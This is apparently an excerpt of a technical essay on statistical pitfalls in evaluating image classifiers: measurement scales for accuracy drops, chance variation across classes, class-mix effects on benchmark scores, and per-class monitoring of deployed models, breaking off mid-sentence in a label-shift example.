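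Even a correctly calculated confidence interval leaves out some uncertainty. *Beyond Anatomy* (2026), a study of brain-scan classifiers, calculates a Wilson interval of 86.3% to 98.3% for a network that got 57 of 60 people right, and notes that the interval does not include how the result might change if the network were trained again. Intervals can also be too narrow when test images are related, as with several photographs of one bear. *Vision-Language Model-Based Phase-OTDR Event Classification* (2026) reports results for vibrations recorded along an optical fibre, with 120 test images per class. Images from the same recording session may resemble each other, so the true uncertainty may be larger than the intervals indicate.

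### Equal in points, unequal in log-odds

Suppose that accuracy falls from 90% to 60% for animals and from 60% to 30% for man-made objects. Which group is more sensitive depends on how one measures the fall:

| Measure | Animals | Man-made objects | Larger fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Percentage points | 30 | 30 | Neither |
| Share of accuracy lost | 33% | 50% | Man-made objects |
| Log-odds | 1.79 | 1.25 | Animals |

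The log-odds of an accuracy *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the number of right answers per wrong one. They are 2.20 at 90%, 0.41 at 60% and −0.85 at 30%. The drop from 90% to 60% for animals is therefore 1.79 in log-odds, and the drop from 60% to 30% for man-made objects is 1.25 (calculated from unrounded values).

Percentage points are the right measure when the number of extra mistakes matters. If a sorting machine handles a thousand objects from each category and an image change lowers its accuracy by 30 percentage points in both, it makes 300 more errors in each. The number of errors it made before doesn't matter to the operator.

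The share of accuracy lost is the right measure when the question is how much of a network's ability survives an image change. If a change hid the identifying part of the object in half of all pictures, regardless of category, it would halve accuracy in both groups, from 90% to 45% and from 60% to 30%. Measured in percentage points, the first group would seem more sensitive, although each recognised object had the same chance of becoming unrecognisable. If random guessing is often correct, evaluators should subtract its accuracy before calculating the share lost, because no image change can reduce it.

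Log-odds are the right scale when the question is about the evidence inside the network. Suppose the network labels a picture correctly when the evidence for the correct label passes a threshold. A manipulation that removes the same amount of evidence from every picture will change more answers in a group where most pictures are close to the threshold than in one where nearly all are far above it. If the evidence follows a logistic distribution, which resembles the normal bell curve, accuracy in both groups will fall by the same number of log-odds. The weakness of this scale is that researchers usually haven't checked the shape of the distribution. *Refining Bayesian hierarchical MPT modeling* finds the same trade-off with a closely related scale for memory experiments, which makes changes near 0% and 100% comparable with changes in the middle but is harder to interpret than probabilities.

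*On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) raised this problem for psychologists who compare probabilities of a correct response. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) illustrates it with a 100-kilometre drive. The same 10 km/h increase in speed saves 30 minutes for someone driving at 40 km/h, but only about 14 minutes for someone driving at 60 km/h.

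Some differences don't depend on the scale. If one group starts higher and ends lower than the other, it has lost more on any scale that keeps accuracies in the same order. This is true of the invented example from the beginning, where the bear fell from 95% to 30% and the hammer from 90% to 70%. Wagenmakers and colleagues checked a year of a journal on ageing and found that only 4 of 66 significant interactions were of this kind. In another 42, the groups seemed to be equal in one condition. The same is true of the table above with 1,000 images per group, where both groups end at 60%. The animals' fall is larger on all three scales, but if their true accuracy on the changed images were slightly higher than the objects', some other scale could remove the difference.

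An evaluator should choose the main scale in advance, based on the question, and report the four accuracies so that readers can calculate results on the other scales. If the scales disagree, the evaluator should report the disagreement and not conclude that one group is more sensitive in general.

Changing the scale cannot fix a comparison made at the floor, where there is little accuracy left to lose, or at the ceiling, and log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%. Testing several strengths of the image change lets the evaluator compare the groups where both are in the middle of the range. *The fate of visual long term memories for images across weeks* (2021) describes a similar precaution in a study of how fast people forget meaningful and meaningless pictures. Memory for pictures shown once or very briefly might have hit the floor, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only pictures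 shown twice for nearly two seconds, and they still found the interaction.

### A hundred equal classes that look unequal

Now suppose that a network has a true accuracy of exactly 70% on each of 100 classes, and the test has 50 images per class. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50) = 6.5 points. Most scores will be fairly close to 70%, but with 100 of them, some will be far off. The documentation of SAS's *D2 Function* gives a formula for the expected distance between the highest and lowest of *K* normally distributed values, in standard deviations:

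*d*₂ = ∫ [1 − (1 − Φ(*x*))ᴷ − Φ(*x*)ᴷ] d*x*,

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. For 100 values it comes to about 5.0, so the best and worst classes will differ by about 32 points. An evaluator might report 85% for one class and 53% for another and start looking for a cause, although the network is equally good at both.

The range due to chance grows with the number of classes. It would be about 20 points for 10 classes and 42 for 1,000, so a wider range on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 doesn't show that a network is more uneven on ImageNet. Drops in accuracy have the same problem. If a single image's contribution to the drop has a standard deviation of 50 points, which is typical of the table above, the drops of 100 equally sensitive classes will range over about 35 points by chance.

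Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied the same problem for groups of people, such as age groups. They showed that several common measures of inequality between groups, including the range, are too high on average. For the variance, they could calculate the excess and remove it:

true variance between classes ≈ variance of the observed scores − average squared standard error.

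In the example with 100 equal classes, the observed variance and the average squared standard error would both be about 42, so the estimated true variance would be about zero, the correct value when the classes don't differ.

Researchers usually put an interval around such an estimate with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the images already tested and recalculates the result. This fails badly here because the redrawing adds the sampling noise a second time. Lum and colleagues simulated 1,000 tests with 100 groups of 50 and a true accuracy of 80% in every group, so the true variance between groups was zero. None of the 95% intervals for the variance contained zero, with or without the correction above. When they also corrected for the noise from redrawing, 99.7% of the intervals contained zero.

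The corrected variance can also improve the scores of single classes. Suppose that the observed scores have a standard deviation of 10 points instead of 6.5. Their variance is 100, and after subtracting 42 for noise, 58 remains. So 58% of the observed variance is real. A shrinkage estimate keeps this share of each class's distance from the mean:

estimate = mean + 0.58 × (observed score − mean).

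A class that scored 50% gets an estimate of 70 + 0.58 × (50 − 70) = 58%. Some classes really are that bad, and shrinkage will make them look better than they are, but on average the estimates are closer to the truth than the raw scores. When comparing animals with man-made objects, one should shrink each class towards its own group's mean, because shrinking both groups towards a common mean would hide part of the difference between them.

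A simpler way to measure accuracy on the worst class is to choose the class using half of the images and score it on the other half. In the example with equal classes, the worst class on the first 25 images would score about 46%. It would score about 70% on the other 25, because the bad luck that got it chosen doesn't carry over. If the second score is also low, the class is probably weak. The changed and unchanged versions of a picture have to stay in the same half. A different split may pick a different class, so it is best to average the results over many random splits. The average may still be higher than the accuracy on the true worst class, since the first half won't always identify it.

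### Many animal classes, not many pictures of a few

The 10-point gap in the table of 1,000 images per group had an interval of 5.5 to 14.5. That interval applies only to new pictures of the same 40 classes, not to animals and man-made objects in general, because the results might differ for another 20 animal classes.

Brain researchers have often made this mistake. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) compares two possible titles for the same study. In one, a brain region responds more to the words "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". In the other, it responds more to nouns than to verbs. Researchers want to make the second claim, but their statistics usually support only the first. Westfall and colleagues reanalysed existing data, allowing for differences between the stimuli, and found that the usual test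 statistics had been 50–200% too high in most of the data sets.

Testing more people didn't make up for using few stimuli. In simulations with moderate differences between stimuli, the correct analysis reduced the standardised effect by 17% with 64 stimuli and 16 participants, but by 67% with 16 stimuli and 64 participants. With more participants, the usual analysis gives a more precise estimate, but only for the same few stimuli. Similarly, running 200 networks on the 40 silhouettes of 2018 would provide a lot of evidence about those silhouettes but little about other animals.

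The number of classes matters most here, as a calculation with the 10-point gap shows. Suppose that the true drops of the classes within a group have a standard deviation of 18 points, and that the pictures within a class have one of 50. With *K* classes per group and *n* pictures per class, the standard error of the gap is

√(2 × (18² / *K* + 50² / (*Kn*))).

| Classes per group | Pictures per class | Pictures per group | 95% interval for the gap |
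| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | −2.4 to 22.4 |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | −1.6 to 21.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 3.3 to 16.7 |

With 20 classes, the interval for the gap between categories includes zero, and using ten times as many pictures of those classes hardly changes that. Spreading the original 1,000 pictures over 100 classes narrows the interval by almost half. The 100 classes can't all be dog breeds, though, because a model is likely to have the same strengths and weaknesses on all of them.

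A mixed-effects model can handle classes and pictures in a single analysis. For picture *i* of class *k*, it is

log-odds of a right answer = β₀ + β₁ × Animal + β₂ × Changed + β₃ × Animal × Changed + *a*ₖ + *b*ₖ × Changed + *u*ᵢ.

"Animal" is 1 for animals and 0 for man-made objects, and "Changed" is 1 for the changed version of a picture and 0 for the original. The β terms are fixed effects, which describe the groups as a whole. β₃ is the interaction, the extra effect of the change on animals. Without the other terms, the earlier example, with falls from 90% to 60% for animals and from 60% to 30% for objects, gives β₀ = 0.41, β₁ = 1.79, β₂ = −1.25 and β₃ = −0.54. The log-odds for changed animals are then 0.41 + 1.79 − 1.25 − 0.54 = 0.41, which corresponds to a probability of 60%.

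The remaining terms are random effects. The model treats the tested classes and pictures as samples from larger populations and estimates how much their members vary. A class with a high *a*ₖ is easy in both versions, and a picture with a high *u*ᵢ is easy for its class. The term *b*ₖ, called a random slope, lets the effect of the change on each class differ from the average effect in its group. The model assumes each kind of random effect follows a normal distribution around zero.

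The random slope is easy to forget, and without it the statistical model treats the change as equally harmful for all animals. Fifty pictures of a bear then count as fifty separate pieces of evidence about animals, and the interval for β₃ will be too narrow. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), an analysis of how well language models mark short exam answers, found that statistical models gave overly optimistic or unstable conclusions when they had no effects that varied by exam question. This happened because a language model can be reliable on some questions and not on others.

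To draw conclusions about a kind of network rather than one trained copy, the evaluator needs to test several copies and add a term for each to the statistical model. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) describes an analysis like this of 72 separately trained language models, with random effects for the test item and the training run. A study of sensitivity would also need a random slope for the training run, since one copy may lose less accuracy on silhouettes than another.

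β₃ is in log-odds, so using this model means comparing groups on that scale. Evaluators who care about extra mistakes can use the fitted model to predict average accuracy for each group and version, then subtract the predictions to get the gap in percentage points.

### What the wrong answers add

Two groups can have the same accuracy after a change and still fail in different ways. The table gives invented answers to 100 silhouettes each of bears, cats and trucks:

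| Silhouette | Answer "bear" | Answer "cat" | Answer "truck" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bear | 60 | 5 | 35 |
| Cat | 5 | 60 | 35 |
| Truck | 20 | 20 | 60 |

Accuracy is 60% in every row. But the network answered "truck" 130 times when there were only 100 trucks, and it mistook bears for trucks more often than trucks for bears. Some of its 60 correct answers on trucks may therefore be lucky guesses.

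Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, measured such differences in direction for people and networks. They used existing answers to photographs from 16 everyday categories under 12 kinds of change, such as noise, lower contrast and rotation, including about 83,000 answers from people. For each pair of categories, they compared the share of the first that got the second's label with the share of the second that got the first's, and summarised the differences in three ways:

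- Breadth is the share of all pairs for which the two shares differ at all.
- Strength is the average difference among those pairs.
- Global asymmetry is the square root of the summed squared differences, divided by the square root of the summed squared error shares. Each pair counts once in each direction.

In the invented table, bears and cats are mistaken for each other equally often. For bears and trucks, and for cats and trucks, the confusion rates in the two directions differ by 0.15. Two of the three pairs are asymmetric, so breadth is 2/3 and strength is 0.15. Global asymmetry is √(4 × 0.15²) / √(2 × 0.05² + 2 × 0.35² + 2 × 0.20²) = 0.52.

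People had a breadth of 0.712 and a strength of 0.042, while the networks had a breadth of 0.535 and a strength of 0.141. This means the networks made fewer lopsided confusions than people, but theirs were much more lopsided. The three standard networks (GoogLeNet, ResNet-152 and VGG-19) had significantly higher global asymmetry than people, even though their accuracy was not significantly different. Fifteen newer systems, including vision transformers, also had narrower and stronger asymmetries than people.

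Training on noisy images lowered global asymmetry to about the human level. But these networks reached that level with weak asymmetries in relatively few pairs (a breadth of 0.503 or 0.583, depending on the training), so their errors still weren't organised like people's. Like the shape-bias ratio, global asymmetry can be the same for very different sets of answers.

The result for strength is more convincing than the one for breadth. A pair counts towards breadth if it shows any difference at all, so collecting more answers tends to raise breadth even if nothing else changes. The human figure pools several people, and Caglar and colleagues found lower breadth for individuals, apparently because each gave fewer answers. Strength is less affected by the number of answers. It was at most 0.043 for every individual and at least 0.121 for the standard networks.

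The label that a network overused also varied across image manipulations, more than it did for people. A network that calls too many things "truck" under noise may not do so with silhouettes, so an evaluator has to count the wrong labels separately for each manipulation.

Caglar and colleagues don't separate animals from man-made objects. With five animal categories and eleven man-made ones, 55 of the 120 category pairs include one of each, so their data could show whether networks mislabel animals as objects more often than objects as animals. If they do, part of the animals' lower accuracy may come from a bias toward object labels when the network's confidence is low. One could check this by repeating the test with only animal labels for the animals and an equal number of object labels for the objects. If the gap between the groups disappears, the network could still tell the animals apart,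 and its bias toward object labels was causing the errors.

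## What uneven sensitivity does to benchmark scores

A benchmark's overall score is an average over its classes, so it depends on how many test images belong to each. If *w*(*c*) is the share of test images from class *c*, and A(*c*, *m*) is a model's accuracy on that class under manipulation *m*, then

overall accuracy = Σ *w*(*c*) × A(*c*, *m*).

The shares add up to 1, and together they are the class mix. Unless a model is equally accurate on every class, changing the mix changes its score even though the model stays the same.

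Suppose two models classify silhouettes. Model A gets 40% of animals and 80% of man-made objects right, while model B gets 60% of animals and 65% of man-made objects right. Both get 70% of everything else right.

| Class mix | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% animals, 50% man-made, 10% other | 63.0% | 63.5% |
| 10% animals, 90% man-made | 76.0% | 64.5% |
| 90% animals, 10% man-made | 44.0% | 60.5% |

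The first mix is roughly ImageNet's, and an evaluator who used it would call the result a tie. But A would be much better for a warehouse, and B for a wildlife camera.

A's lead over B is 15 times the share of man-made objects minus 20 times the share of animals, so A leads if there are more than four man-made objects for every three animals. ImageNet's 522 "artifact" classes and 398 "animal" classes fall just short of that ratio. Replacing nine of the remaining classes with man-made ones would put A ahead.

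The accuracy on each group is also an average. If model A recognised 70% of the silhouettes in ImageNet's 118 dog classes, it would need only 27% on the other 280 animal classes to reach its 40% average for animals. That average would then be too high for wildlife camera images, which rarely show domestic dogs.

Recalculating a score for a new mix of classes also assumes that accuracy on each class stays the same. Accuracy may change with a wildlife camera, for example, because the camera takes pictures at night and its operator may give the model a shorter list of labels.

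### A benchmark without animals

Weighting cannot help if the test leaves a group out. An older example is ObjectNet (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019), a set of 50,000 photographs that people were paid to take in their homes. An app showed each person which object to use, how to turn it, which room to put it in and where to hold the camera. This gave many unusual views, such as a chair lying on its side in a bathroom.

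Barbu and colleagues started with 420 common household objects. They dropped 55 because the objects were hard to move, dangerous, confusing, private or alive, and another 52 because too few people owned them. The remaining 313 classes include "stuffed animal" and "dog bed" but no animals.

Six networks from 2012 to 2018 were 40–45 points less accurate on ObjectNet's photographs of the 113 classes it shares with ImageNet than on ImageNet's own photographs of those classes. The drop is strong evidence that the networks had trouble with household objects in unusual views, but it doesn't show whether they would have done better or worse on animals.

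Other tests have the opposite gap. The visual anagrams of Doshi and colleagues and the odd generated pictures used by Jia and colleagues show only animals. An evaluator can't fill the gap by comparing a score from one of these tests with an ObjectNet score, because the images differ in much more than the kind of object.

A benchmark can also cover the right classes but leave out the image change that matters. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many popular robustness benchmarks don't include the harmful changes in misleading cues they are supposed to test. For example, if every lion in a test set is on the savannah, the test can't reveal that a model recognises lions by the background.

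### Equal weights, weights from use and the worst class

Weighting every class equally shows how well a model handles the whole list of labels. This makes sense for comparing research models, since nobody knows yet where people will use them. Weighting classes to match a particular use instead predicts how many mistakes the user will see.

Barbu and colleagues aimed for classes of roughly equal size. People would otherwise have photographed mainly the most common objects, so the app offered scarce classes more often. Borji (2020) reports in *ObjectNet Dataset* that the 113 shared classes still have between 55 and 284 images each. A plain average over images therefore counts the largest class about five times as much as the smallest.

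Weights based on expected use are only as accurate as the forecast of that use. In the example, A's lead shrinks by 0.35 points for every percentage point of the mix that moves from man-made objects to animals. If "other" stays at 10% and a user expects between 30% and 50% animals, the result could range from a 3-point lead for A to a 4-point lead for B, so the user doesn't know enough about the mix to choose a model by overall accuracy.

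Both kinds of average can hide a failure on a rare class. If one image in a thousand shows a wheelchair and accuracy on wheelchairs falls from 90% to zero, the use-weighted score falls by only 0.09 points. A worst-class score would reveal the failure, but it is noisy and excludes every other class.

The worst-class score can also be close to zero. On ObjectNet, ResNet-152 averaged 29% but scored under 5% on French presses, pitchers and plates. If most networks have some class near zero, you can't tell from their worst-class scores which network is better. The score of the worst group is often more useful because it depends on many more images. In the example, it is 40% for A and 60% for B, whatever the class mix.

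### Breakdowns that changed a conclusion

Borji suspected that the networks did badly on ObjectNet partly because the photographs were cluttered. He drew a box around the labelled object in each of the 18,574 images from the shared classes and tested six networks on the boxed areas alone. Accuracy was 20–30 points higher than in his own tests on the whole images, but only 10–15 points above the higher whole-image results Barbu and colleagues had published, so clutter explained only part of the original drop.

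The effect was uneven across classes. Accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%, making them the second-easiest class. An evaluator who saw only the whole-image results would have concluded that networks were bad at recognising bananas, although the main problem was the other things in the picture.

Barbu and colleagues broke down ResNet-152's accuracy by shooting conditions and found gaps of 15 points between the best and worst backgrounds, 15 between viewpoints and 20 between rotations. But they ranked the conditions separately for each class before averaging, so the "best" background could be the kitchen for hammers and the bedroom for mugs. Ranking this way lets chance widen the gaps. With about 41 images per class in each of four rooms and an accuracy of 29%, the best and worst rooms would differ by nearly 15 points even if all four were equally easy. For the three viewpoints, chance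 alone would produce a gap of about 10 points. Both figures would be somewhat lower in practice because accuracy varies between classes. Background may well affect accuracy, but this breakdown is poor evidence of how much.

Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-X*, broke down results for ordinary photographs. Annotators compared each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with three typical images of its class and marked how it differed, choosing from 16 factors such as pose, background, colour and texture. The researchers also sorted the classes into 17 groups, including dogs, snakes, furniture and "commodity" (clothing and home appliances). They then calculated

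error ratio = error rate on images with the factor / error rate on all images.

A vision transformer with 84% accuracy misclassified about a third of images with unusual textures, hidden objects or unusual subtypes, just over twice its overall error rate. Its weak points also differed between object groups. They were hidden objects for snakes and vessels; style, darkness and texture for commodities; and differences between breeds and the presence of several objects for dogs.

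Some of these group results must depend on very few images. The analysis used only the main difference in each image, and the main difference was a second object in just 41 of the 50,000 images. If dogs made up their usual share of these images, about five of the 41 showed dogs.

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also trained ResNet-50s on images with randomly altered colours. They report that the networks became more robust to unusual colours but, surprisingly, less robust to unusual poses. Dog photographs vary more than average in pose and less in colour, while photographs of commodities, such as clothes, show the opposite pattern, so this training may suit clothes better than dogs.

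However, the error ratio can produce such a trade-off by itself. Suppose a network makes 1,000 errors, 300 of them on unusual poses. If training removes 100 errors on unusual colours and changes nothing else, poses account for 300 of 900 errors, and their error ratio rises by 11% even though the network is no worse at poses. Because each image has only one main factor, a lower ratio for one factor always means a higher ratio for at least one other. Comparing the accuracy on each factor before and after training would show whether the network actually got worse at poses.

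A comparison of newer models gives a clearer case of a changed ranking. Yu and colleagues asked vision-language models yes-or-no questions about narrow categories in four kinds of image. The last column is the plain average:

| Model | Aircraft | Dog breeds | Skin conditions | Remote sensing | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA | 77.6% | 77.5% | 59.6% | 71.6% | 71.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 89.6% | 94.5% | 60.1% | 65.1% | 77.3% |
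| Qwen3-VL | 81.4% | 92.5% | 67.7% | 62.9% | 76.1% |
| InternVL3 | 86.9% | 92.5% | 66.8% | 74.0% | 80.0% |

InternVL3 has the highest average, but it leads only on remote sensing (satellite and aerial images). Qwen2.5-VL is better on dogs and on ordinary photographs of aircraft. It beats LLaVA by 12 points on the aircraft photographs and loses to it by 6.5 on remote sensing. In a test of only these two sets, LLaVA would score higher than Qwen2.5-VL if remote sensing supplied more than about 65% of the questions.

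This reversal depends on the answer format. On multiple-choice questions about the same remote-sensing images, Qwen2.5-VL beat LLaVA, 70.1% to 60.3%. The images were also unchanged, so the table shows that models differ in which categories are difficult for them, but it doesn't measure their sensitivity to image changes.

*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that several widely used benchmarks contain sets of new images on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data have lower accuracy. Some of these sets contained more than half of the test images. According to Jarvis, in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, chest X-ray models that improved overall got worse on patients with an enlarged heart or central chest cavity, and on those with conditions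 of the pleura, the lining around the lungs.

Salaudeen and colleagues found their sets with a program that searches for images where the usual relationship reverses. Such a search can pick up some images on which the better models did worse only by chance. The results for named medical conditions are easier to check, because a hospital can test the same models on new patients with those conditions.

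### The case for a single number

Choosing one model requires some way to combine the results, and a single score fixed in advance leaves less room to pick a favourable one afterwards. Rankings by overall accuracy have also been fairly stable. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes a new test set for ImageNet's classes. On one version, none of the 13 leading models moved more than one place in the ranking. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) cites a comparison in which six learning methods that had raised accuracy on ImageNet brought similar gains when researchers retrained them on ImageNot, an alternative image set. Cropping ObjectNet images doesn't seem to change the ranking either. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) reports higher scores on the cropped images but the same trend across its models.

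Even ImageNet-X supports using a single accuracy score to some extent. Across 209 models, overall accuracy predicted accuracy on each factor well. If a new model is better than an old one at nearly everything, a breakdown will add little.

But these comparisons don't test large changes in the class mix. The new ImageNet test set uses the same classes as the old one. ImageNot retrains the networks, so it shows that a learning method works on other images, not that a trained network does. In ImageNet-X, pose or background is the main difference in about 30,000 of the 50,000 images, so overall accuracy necessarily predicts accuracy on those two factors because it largely consists of it. The 209 models also cover a wide range of overall accuracy, whereas a buyer usually chooses between models with similar scores.

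Rankings can change more when the task changes. *LOVM* (2023) compares ways of predicting which vision-language model will do best on a new data set. Ranking the models by ImageNet accuracy gives the same order for every data set, so it can't predict how the order changes from one to another.

Evaluators can check whether a single score is enough by comparing the models within each group. If one model leads in every group, it will lead under any mix of those groups, provided the mix within each group stays the same. If the lead changes between groups, as it does for models A and B, evaluators need to report the group scores alongside the overall score.

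### More images, more comparisons and convenient groups

Reporting accuracy by group takes more images than reporting a single score. For an accuracy of about 65%, a 95% interval of plus or minus 3 points requires roughly 970 images. The same precision would take about 16,500 images in total for each of ImageNet-X's 17 groups to reach it, and almost a million for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. ImageNet's 50,000 validation images are enough for broad groups of fairly even size, but not for single classes.

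Testing more groups also makes false alarms more likely. Seventeen groups and 16 factors give 272 combinations. If a model had no real weak points and the evaluator tested each combination at the usual 5% level, about 14 would look significant by chance. The evaluator can choose a few main comparisons in advance and treat the other results as leads to check in the next test.

Apparent changes in ranking need the same caution. *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing* (2026) compares how three measures rank 16 CLIP-type models. Across the three pairs of measures, two models swapped places in 90 cases. Only seven of these remained when the interval for the difference between the two models had to exclude zero on both measures. The same rule would work for categories. An evaluator should report that A and B change places only if the intervals for A's lead on man-made objects and B's lead on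 animals both exclude zero.

The hardest cost to control is that someone can draw the groups to suit a result. Suppose that models A and B have the same accuracies as before on every kind of animal and every kind of man-made object, and that an evaluator gives every group equal weight:

| Groups | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Animals, tools, furniture, vehicles | 70.0% | 63.8% |
| Mammals, birds, insects, man-made objects | 50.0% | 61.3% |

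Each grouping looks reasonable, but the first favours A and the second favours B. A grouping can favour one model without anyone intending to mislead. ImageNet-X has five groups of animals (dogs, birds, insects, primates and snakes), nine of man-made objects and three others. If all 17 groups had equal weight, A would beat B by 66.5% to 64.4%, although the two are almost tied when every ImageNet class has equal weight.

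Evaluators can reduce the problem by taking the groups from an existing scheme, such as WordNet, before seeing any results. They should also average over groups only if they have a reason for the weights, such as the model's expected use.

### What a report should contain

A useful report would let a reader recalculate the score for a different class mix. The entries on the right continue the invented example:

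| Item | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Classes tested, and important ones left out | 40 animal, 50 man-made and 10 other classes; no fish |
| Definition of the groups, and when the evaluator chose it | WordNet's "animal" and "artifact", chosen before the test |
| Manipulation, strength and answer format | Black silhouettes on white; one answer from 100 labels |
| Number of images | 50 per class |
| Accuracy before and after the change, by group, with intervals | Model A: animals 90% → 40%, man-made objects 92% → 80% |
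| Overall accuracy with equal class weights | A 63.0%, B 63.5% |
| Overall accuracy with the expected mix | Wildlife camera with 90% animals: A 44.0%, B 60.5% |
| Mix at which the ranking changes | A leads above four man-made objects for every three animals |
| Worst group | Animals for both models: A 40%, B 60% |
| Worst class | Chosen on half of the images and scored on the other half |
| Every answer | A public file with the image, the correct label and each model's answer |

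Most of this takes little extra work once the test is finished, because the evaluator already has the answers. Publishing them, as Gavrikov and colleagues did, makes it much harder to obscure results with a convenient grouping, since readers who distrust the groups can regroup the answers themselves.

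## What it means for monitoring a deployed system

Once a model is in use, nobody controls which objects appear or how the images change. For example, a wildlife camera's lens may fog up in the same month that the deer leave. The operator also can't measure sensitivity as an evaluator does, because a foggy picture of a deer has no clear version to compare it with. Instead, the operator monitors the running system by collecting figures that should reveal a loss of accuracy. If these figures are averaged over all classes, they can hide a failure in one class, as benchmark scores do.

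### Errors, confidence and image statistics

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of academic and industry publications, separates methods that count errors from methods that compare data over time. Counting errors measures lost accuracy directly but requires true labels. Comparing data, such as the brightness or sharpness of incoming images, needs no labels but can flag harmless changes. Operators without labels can also track the model's uncertainty, for example through the average probability it assigns to its top answer.

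Image statistics pooled over all classes don't show which classes a change affects. Fog lowers average sharpness by the same amount whether the model stops recognising bears or still recognises every class. Operators can estimate the loss in each class by combining these statistics with test results by class. If 30% of images are now foggy, and fog lowered accuracy in testing by 40 points on bears and 5 on trucks, the operator should expect accuracy to fall by about 12 points on bears and 1.5 on trucks. This assumes that the real fog resembles the test fog and is equally common in pictures of bears and trucks.

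Average confidence can hide a failure in one class if that class is rare or if the model is confident in its wrong answers. Calibration, the match between a model's probabilities and how often it is right, can also look good overall when it is poor within individual categories. Suppose a model gives every answer a probability of 80% but is right on 70% of animals and 90% of man-made objects. If both are equally common, the model is right 80% of the time overall, so it looks perfectly calibrated.

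### A 40-point loss that lowers the average by 0.8

Suppose a model is 90% accurate on every class, and its accuracy then falls to 50% on a class that makes up 2% of the traffic. Overall accuracy falls by 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 points. If the operator labels 1,000 random images, the standard error of overall accuracy is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) = 0.95 points, so the fall is smaller than one standard error. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 11,000 labelled images.

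The sample of 1,000 contains about 20 images of the failing class. At 90% accuracy, the operator would expect the model to get 18 of them right, but after a 40-point fall it would get about 10. That fall is six times the standard error for 20 images at 90% accuracy, which is 6.7 points. The overall accuracy hides it by averaging those 20 images with 980 others.

*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) discusses a skin cancer app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8% in detecting melanoma. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program could score about as well without ever detecting it.

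### A thousand alarms

If each of 1,000 classes has its own alarm with a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 50 alarms will go off in every round even when nothing is wrong. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) describes a similar problem in a simulation with tabular data. With 22 input features tested at every step, occasional alerts appeared before anything had changed, and the alerts didn't track the size of the later change. None of the monitors reliably signaled the fall in the classifier's precision (the share of its positive answers that were right) from 0.78 to below 0.70.

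The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of classes, 1,000, so each class has at most a 0.005% chance of a false alarm. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. It sorts the classes by *p*-value from lowest to highest, finds the last one whose *p*-value is at most 5% × its rank / 1,000, and flags that class and all those before it. Operators can also flag classes with a looser rule first, then retest those classes on new images.

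The table compares these rules when each class has 20 labelled images and a failing class's accuracy drops from its normal 90% to 50%. For Benjamini–Hochberg, it also assumes that 25 classes fail at once, because that rule's cut-off depends on how many classes fail.

| Rule | Alarm if this many are right | False alarms per 1,000 healthy classes | Failing classes caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
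| No correction | 15 or fewer | 43 | 99% |
| Bonferroni | 10 or fewer | 0.007 | 59% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | Usually 12 or fewer | 0.4 | 87% |
| No correction, then a second check | 15 or fewer, twice | 2 | 99% |

The second check works very well here and needs only about 860 extra labels for the false alarms, on top of the 20,000 for the first round. But it delays the alarm, and it will miss a failure that ends before the second check.

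Few operators can label 20,000 images per round. Pooling classes into category groups takes far fewer labels, and it works when accuracy falls across the whole group. If animals make up 400 of 1,000 labelled images and accuracy on every animal class falls by 4 points, the drop is 2.7 standard errors in the animal average but only 1.7 in the overall score. But if accuracy falls only on the class with 2% of the traffic, its 40-point loss lowers the animal average by 2 points, or 1.3 standard errors, which probably won't trigger the alarm.

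An operator who has tested the model under blur could therefore monitor the classes that lost the most accuracy as one group, even if that group includes both terriers and bath towels. These classes are the most likely to fail together when the lens gets dirty, so they may be a better group to monitor than "animals".

Accumulating evidence over time also helps with rare classes. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart could add 0.7 for every wrong answer on a class and subtract 0.3 for every right one, without going below zero. At 10% errors the total keeps returning to zero, while at 50% it rises by an average of 0.2 per image until it crosses an alarm threshold. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) uses a CUSUM to monitor an image classifier's calibration without access to its internals. Running a separate chart for each category group would prevent errors in opposite directions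 from cancelling out, as in the example with animals and man-made objects.

### Fewer bears, or bears that the model misses

A deployed model's overall accuracy, like a benchmark score, can fall just because the class mix has changed. Suppose a model is 80% accurate on animals and 95% accurate on man-made objects, and both are equally common, so its overall accuracy is 87.5%. If animals rise to 70% of the images, overall accuracy drops to 84.5%, even though the model has not got worse at either category. The same drop would occur if the mix stayed the same but accuracy on animals fell to 74%.

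Label-shift estimation tries to recover the new class mix without new labels. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, assume that the classes become more or less common but that the images within each class look the same as before. The method starts with a confusion matrix from labelled test images, which gives the share of each class that receives each answer. Here is an invented one:

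| Model's answer | Bears | Trucks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Bear" | 90% | 5% |
| "Truck" | 10% | 95% |

If *b* is the true share of bears in use, then

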